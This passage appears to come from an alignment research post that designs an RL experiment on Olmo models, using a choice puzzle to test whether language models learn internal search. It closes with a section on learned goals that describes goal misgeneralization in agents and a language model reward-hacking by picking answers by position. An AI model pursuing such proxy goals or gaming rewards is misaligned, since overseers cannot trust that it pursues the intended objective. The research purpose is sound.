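The fixed number of layers still limits internal search. In the discussion of *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, one participant considers the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to fit a weight limit. The participant expects a transformer to learn the standard step-by-step algorithm if it has more layers than the weight limit, and perhaps an approximation if it has fewer.

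### Published proposals

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, asked how varied environments, memory, built-in search and the biases of training affect whether a network learns to search. He also asked whether a model would learn search better if its amount of computation could vary, as it now does in models that write out their reasoning. The post lists questions and short proposals but does not specify settings or numbers of runs.

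A more detailed plan came from Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *understanding mesa optimization using toy models*. They were training small transformers from scratch to write the shortest path through a maze, given as a list of connected squares. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route. They planned to test the models on:

- mazes of other sizes
- mazes from other generating programs
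- mazes with several routes of different lengths
- open fields without walls.

As a baseline, they proposed a solver that never crosses walls but chooses at random at forks. They would measure how often a model chose correctly at forks, and use probes to check whether its activations already represented squares further along the path. They also hoped to change the model's internal representation of the destination and see whether the model then headed somewhere else.

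The group expected any search to operate on top of heuristics, and thought it fairly plausible that the models would learn no systematic search. Their plan mostly varies the test mazes, so it could show what a trained model had learned but not which training conditions led to search. It also trains the models on examples of correct paths rather than with rewards.

The chess sweep varied only model size and the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. No published proposal appears to combine the conditions above in one experiment on pretrained language models, so the design below draws on parts of existing studies, and nobody has run it.

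### The variables

Four variables make up the main sweep:

| Condition | Variable | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Search is within reach of training | Share of added solutions with a false start | 0%, 1%, 20% |
| The task branches | Steps × options per step | 2 × 8, 3 × 4, 6 × 2 |
| Tasks are varied | Kinds of puzzle in training | 1, 8 |
| Computation is available at the time of use | Token limit per attempt | 512, 2,048, 8,192 |

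Smaller follow-up experiments would vary model size, group size and training budget. Simplicity bias is hard to set directly. Experimenters could penalize large weights during reinforcement learning, but pretraining has already shaped the weights by then, and a network with small weights need not correspond to a short program.

### A puzzle with separate depth and branching

Countdown is awkward for this purpose because each extra number adds both a step and more options per step. A puzzle with a fixed list of choices avoids the problem. The solver receives a starting number and a target, and picks one operation at each step. For example:

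- Start with 5.
- Add 3 or double.
- Subtract 4 or triple.
- Add 7 or double.

The eight possible results are 11, 8, 31, 48, 13, 12, 37 and 60. If the target is 37, the only solution is to double, triple and add 7.

All three settings in the sweep have 64 possible endings, because 8² = 4³ = 2⁶ = 64. A random guess therefore succeeds equally often in each, but starting over takes more moves in some than in others. The table gives the number of forward moves needed to try all 64 endings.

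| Steps × options | Starting over each time | Going back one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | 128 | 72 |
| 3 × 4 | 192 | 84 |
| 6 × 2 | 384 | 126 |

If each move takes about ten tokens, a model that backtracks can try every ending of the deepest puzzle in 1,260 tokens, while one that starts over after each wrong ending needs 3,840. With the middle limit of 2,048 tokens, only the model that backtracks is certain to find the answer. On the shallowest puzzle, both models can try every ending within the limit. If outcome reward teaches backtracking because the task requires it, backtracking should appear mainly in deep puzzles with the middle limit.

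Some puzzles have shortcuts. For example, if the target is 37, the last step cannot be doubling because 37 is odd. A solver can also work backwards from the target, which counts as search if it tries and rejects options along the way. To distinguish search from rules of thumb, some test puzzles should have targets that don't rule out any option so easily.

### Starting models and search traces

The Olmo models suit the sweep well because their training data is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a ready-made setup for reinforcement learning from its base model, whose problems do not overlap with the pretraining or mid-training data. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK's AI Security Institute has already applied reinforcement learning to the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the smallest model, researchers could repeat the pretraining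 of Bansal and colleagues, who trained a model with 1 billion parameters using OLMo 2's design and a public data mixture.

The Olmo 3 setup starts after mid-training, which already included reasoning transcripts, so the sweep would have to start from an earlier checkpoint and add its own mid-training data. The 1% and 20% settings follow Zhang and colleagues, who found that small shares of relevant pretraining data can matter a great deal. In the 0% setting, the experimenters would add no searches, but the model would still see some in web text. With public data, they could at least look for them.

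The solutions without false starts should match the others in length, subject and number of correct answers. Those with false starts should come from a solver that uses each failure to decide what to try next. Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown solutions that listed randomly chosen wrong expressions before the right one. It solved 25% of four-number puzzles within 32 attempts, while a copy trained on correct answers alone solved 82%. The researchers ran each version only once, but the gap suggests that a list of unrelated failures is a poor example of search.

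### Variety, group size and training budget

Hubinger and colleagues' argument concerns variety under a fixed budget, so runs with one kind of puzzle and runs with eight should train on the same total number of problems. Each kind then gets only one eighth as much practice in the mixed runs, so experimenters can also compare the mixed models with checkpoints from one eighth of the way through the single-puzzle runs.

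Some evidence already suggests that variety within one puzzle helps. Park and colleagues trained the same small model on random selections of their Countdown patterns. With 30% of the patterns, one of three runs got past earning only the format reward. With 40%, two did, and with 50%, all three did. When they removed only the hardest patterns, every run failed, so difficulty matters as well as variety.

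Studies disagree about the best group size. Small groups worked better in the key-and-hammer game, but Bansal and colleagues found that group size did not change the final result. Park and colleagues found that larger groups made training more stable, but keeping them until the end of training lowered the final score. The main sweep could use groups of eight throughout, and the follow-up could compare groups of four, eight and 32 while holding the total number of attempts constant.

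If the learning rate stays constant, checkpoints from a long run show what a shorter run would have achieved, so varying the training budget requires fewer extra runs. Experimenters should extend some failed runs to four times the budget, since a rare behaviour may only need more opportunities to succeed.

### Measurements

The experimenters would first sample each starting model many times. Without this baseline, differences between starting models could look like effects of training, because Bansal and colleagues found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. The experimenters should give the starting model far more attempts than the trained one, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, and also compare the two at an equal number of candidates tried.

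Every line of an answer contains a known operation, so a program can count the candidates, the returns to earlier steps and the repetitions without a language model. It can also record when each behaviour first appears and how often it recurs. Abdulsalam and colleagues tracked their model's shortcuts this way and found that most of the shortcuts it used at the end of training had appeared at earlier checkpoints.

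To test generalization, the experimenters would leave certain sequences of operations, such as doubling followed by tripling, out of training, then test the model on those sequences and on deeper puzzles. Park and colleagues' model produced more than 95% of the four-number patterns after training on a random half of them. Using only puzzles with a single winning path would ensure that training never rewards an omitted sequence.

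To test whether the written search affects the answer, the experimenters would cut the text short, replace the failed candidates with ones from another puzzle, and change a verdict, as suggested earlier. They could also disable the attention heads that compare results with the target, as Lee and colleagues did, and check whether the model stops recognizing solutions to new kinds of puzzle.

Before the sweep begins, researchers should fix a rule for when a run counts as having learned to search. For instance, the model might have to continue after most failed candidates, rarely repeat itself, and lose at least ten percentage points of accuracy when its failed candidates are replaced with ones from another puzzle. Otherwise, researchers could choose whichever measure gives the most interesting result.

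### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Effect of added search traces | Deep puzzles with 2,048 tokens | Failed candidates replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only amplifies existing search | Necessary at any budget | No backtracking without traces | Accuracy falls in models given traces |
| The task's demands produce search | Helpful but not necessary | Backtracking replaces starting over | Accuracy falls, even without traces |
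| Rare early successes are the obstacle | Similar to that of a larger budget | Backtracking appears if the budget is large enough | Accuracy falls in successful runs |
| Training finds rules of thumb | Changes the style of answers | Accuracy rises only where shortcuts exist | Accuracy barely changes |

The extended runs matter most for distinguishing amplification from rare successes. If models without added traces fail on the normal budget but learn to backtrack on four times as much, the traces would have saved training time rather than supplied a behavior that outcome reward could not produce. If the models still fail with the larger budget, the result is less conclusive, because an even larger one might have worked.

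Hubinger and colleagues would expect search to be more common with eight kinds of puzzle than with one, so varying the number of kinds tests their argument. If the objection about how much compute search needs is right, variety should matter less than whether the puzzles have shortcuts, and search should be most common when the token limit is high.

More than one hypothesis may be partly right. A model could use rules of thumb to choose its first few candidates and search only if they fail. In that case, replacing the failed candidates would reduce accuracy on hard puzzles but not on easy ones.

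### Number of runs and cost

The main sweep has 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations of settings, or 270 runs with five random seeds per combination. Testing every combination with three group sizes and three training budgets would raise the total to 2,430 runs, so those variables belong in follow-up experiments.

Repeated runs are necessary because training on rare behaviours tends to succeed completely or not at all. Even ten runs leave much uncertainty. If five of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Three successes in ten under one setting and seven in ten under another would not establish a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

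With only five seeds per setting, even a setting that never succeeds could have a true success rate as high as 52%. Pooling settings gives more precise estimates. Each token limit covers 90 of the 270 runs, so if 45 of those succeed, the plausible range for the true success rate narrows to about 39–61%. Pooled results can show that a longer limit helps on average, but they are much weaker evidence about particular combinations, such as deep puzzles with the middle limit. Experimenters should add seeds to the few combinations whose results would best distinguish between the hypotheses.

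Mid-training also needs to be repeated. If all 90 runs with 20% search traces start from the same mid-trained model, an accident in that model's training would affect all of them. Separately mid-training five models for each share of traces, one per seed, would avoid this but require 15 mid-training runs.

Park and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-weight model in about eight hours on four H100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. At that rate, 270 runs take 8,640 GPU-hours and cost roughly $17,000 at $2 per hour, the approximate price implied by the figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But they limited answers to 1,024 tokens. The three limits in this design average 3,584 tokens, so the cost could reach about $60,000 if every answer reached its limit, not including mid-training and testing.

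The full sweep is impractical for most groups on larger models. Khatri and colleagues used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for each of their initial comparisons with an 8-billion-weight model. At 3,500 each, 270 runs would take 945,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the 400,000 in their whole study. For their longer comparisons, they combined the best choices and then reversed one at a time. A follow-up on the 7-billion-weight Olmo model could work in the same way, starting from the combination that most favoured search in the small model and changing each of the four variables once. This would require five settings and 25 runs, or 87,500 GPU-hours at the same rate. A few runs at 32 billion weights could then test whether the direction of each effect holds.

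### Testing which goal a model has learned

Countdown cannot show what objective a model has learned, because the prompt states the goal. A model that tries to reach the target in the prompt behaves the same whether it has a lasting objective of its own or is following instructions. The choice puzzle has the same limitation as long as it includes a target.

Researchers have studied learned goals by training agents in settings where two goals coincide. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent no longer plays well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting spheres in the right order and learned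 to follow a partner that knew the order. It kept following when a new partner took the wrong route, although the training reward had always been correct.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in a language model, though the behavior the model learned requires no search. The correct answer in the training questions was always option A, and the model learned to choose by position.

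A variant of the choice puzzle could combine search with an unstated goal. The prompt gives the starting number and the options but no target, and the model has to learn from rewards which results count. Suppose the model is rewarded for reaching a multiple of 5. In the puzzle that starts with 5, the only multiple of 5 is 60, which is also the largest result. A model trained on such puzzles could learn to look for either multiples of 5 or the largest result. If the starting number changes to 4 and the options stay the same, the results are 10, 6, 28, 42, 11, 8, 31 and 48. A model that learned to look for multiples of 5 should choose 10, and one that learned to look for the largest result should choose 48. Any other answer suggests a failure of capability.

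In this example, 48 is the easier goal because the model can reach it without search, by picking the operation that gives the larger number at each step. To test the objective of a model that does search, experimenters should pair goals that both require trying several endings, such as a multiple of 5 and a multiple of 7. They should also reward each goal in half of the runs, in case pretraining has made the model favour one of them.

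The most useful variable is how often the two goals require different actions during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner. If other layouts are rare, an agent that always goes to the corner earns nearly the maximum reward. In the puzzle, if the goals required different actions in 1% of cases, a model that perfectly pursued the wrong goal would earn 99% of the reward. If they never did, the rewards would not indicate which goal was intended, and the result would show only which goal training happens to favour. Testing rates of 0%, 1% and 10%, with two rewarded goals and five seeds per combination, would take another 30 runs.

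A model's learned goal is easier to observe when it writes out its search, because the text shows which results it stops at. For example, it might write 10, reject it and continue until it reaches a multiple of 7. Experimenters could test this stopping rule by inserting 10 or a multiple of 7 into an unfinished search and seeing which one ends it.

Even a consistent stopping rule is evidence only about behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system appears to pursue from the one it uses internally to compare options. To investigate the internal objective, researchers could adapt the maze group's plan for redirecting a model. They would look for the activations that distinguish accepted from rejected results, change them to favour multiples of 7, and see whether the model then searches for those instead.
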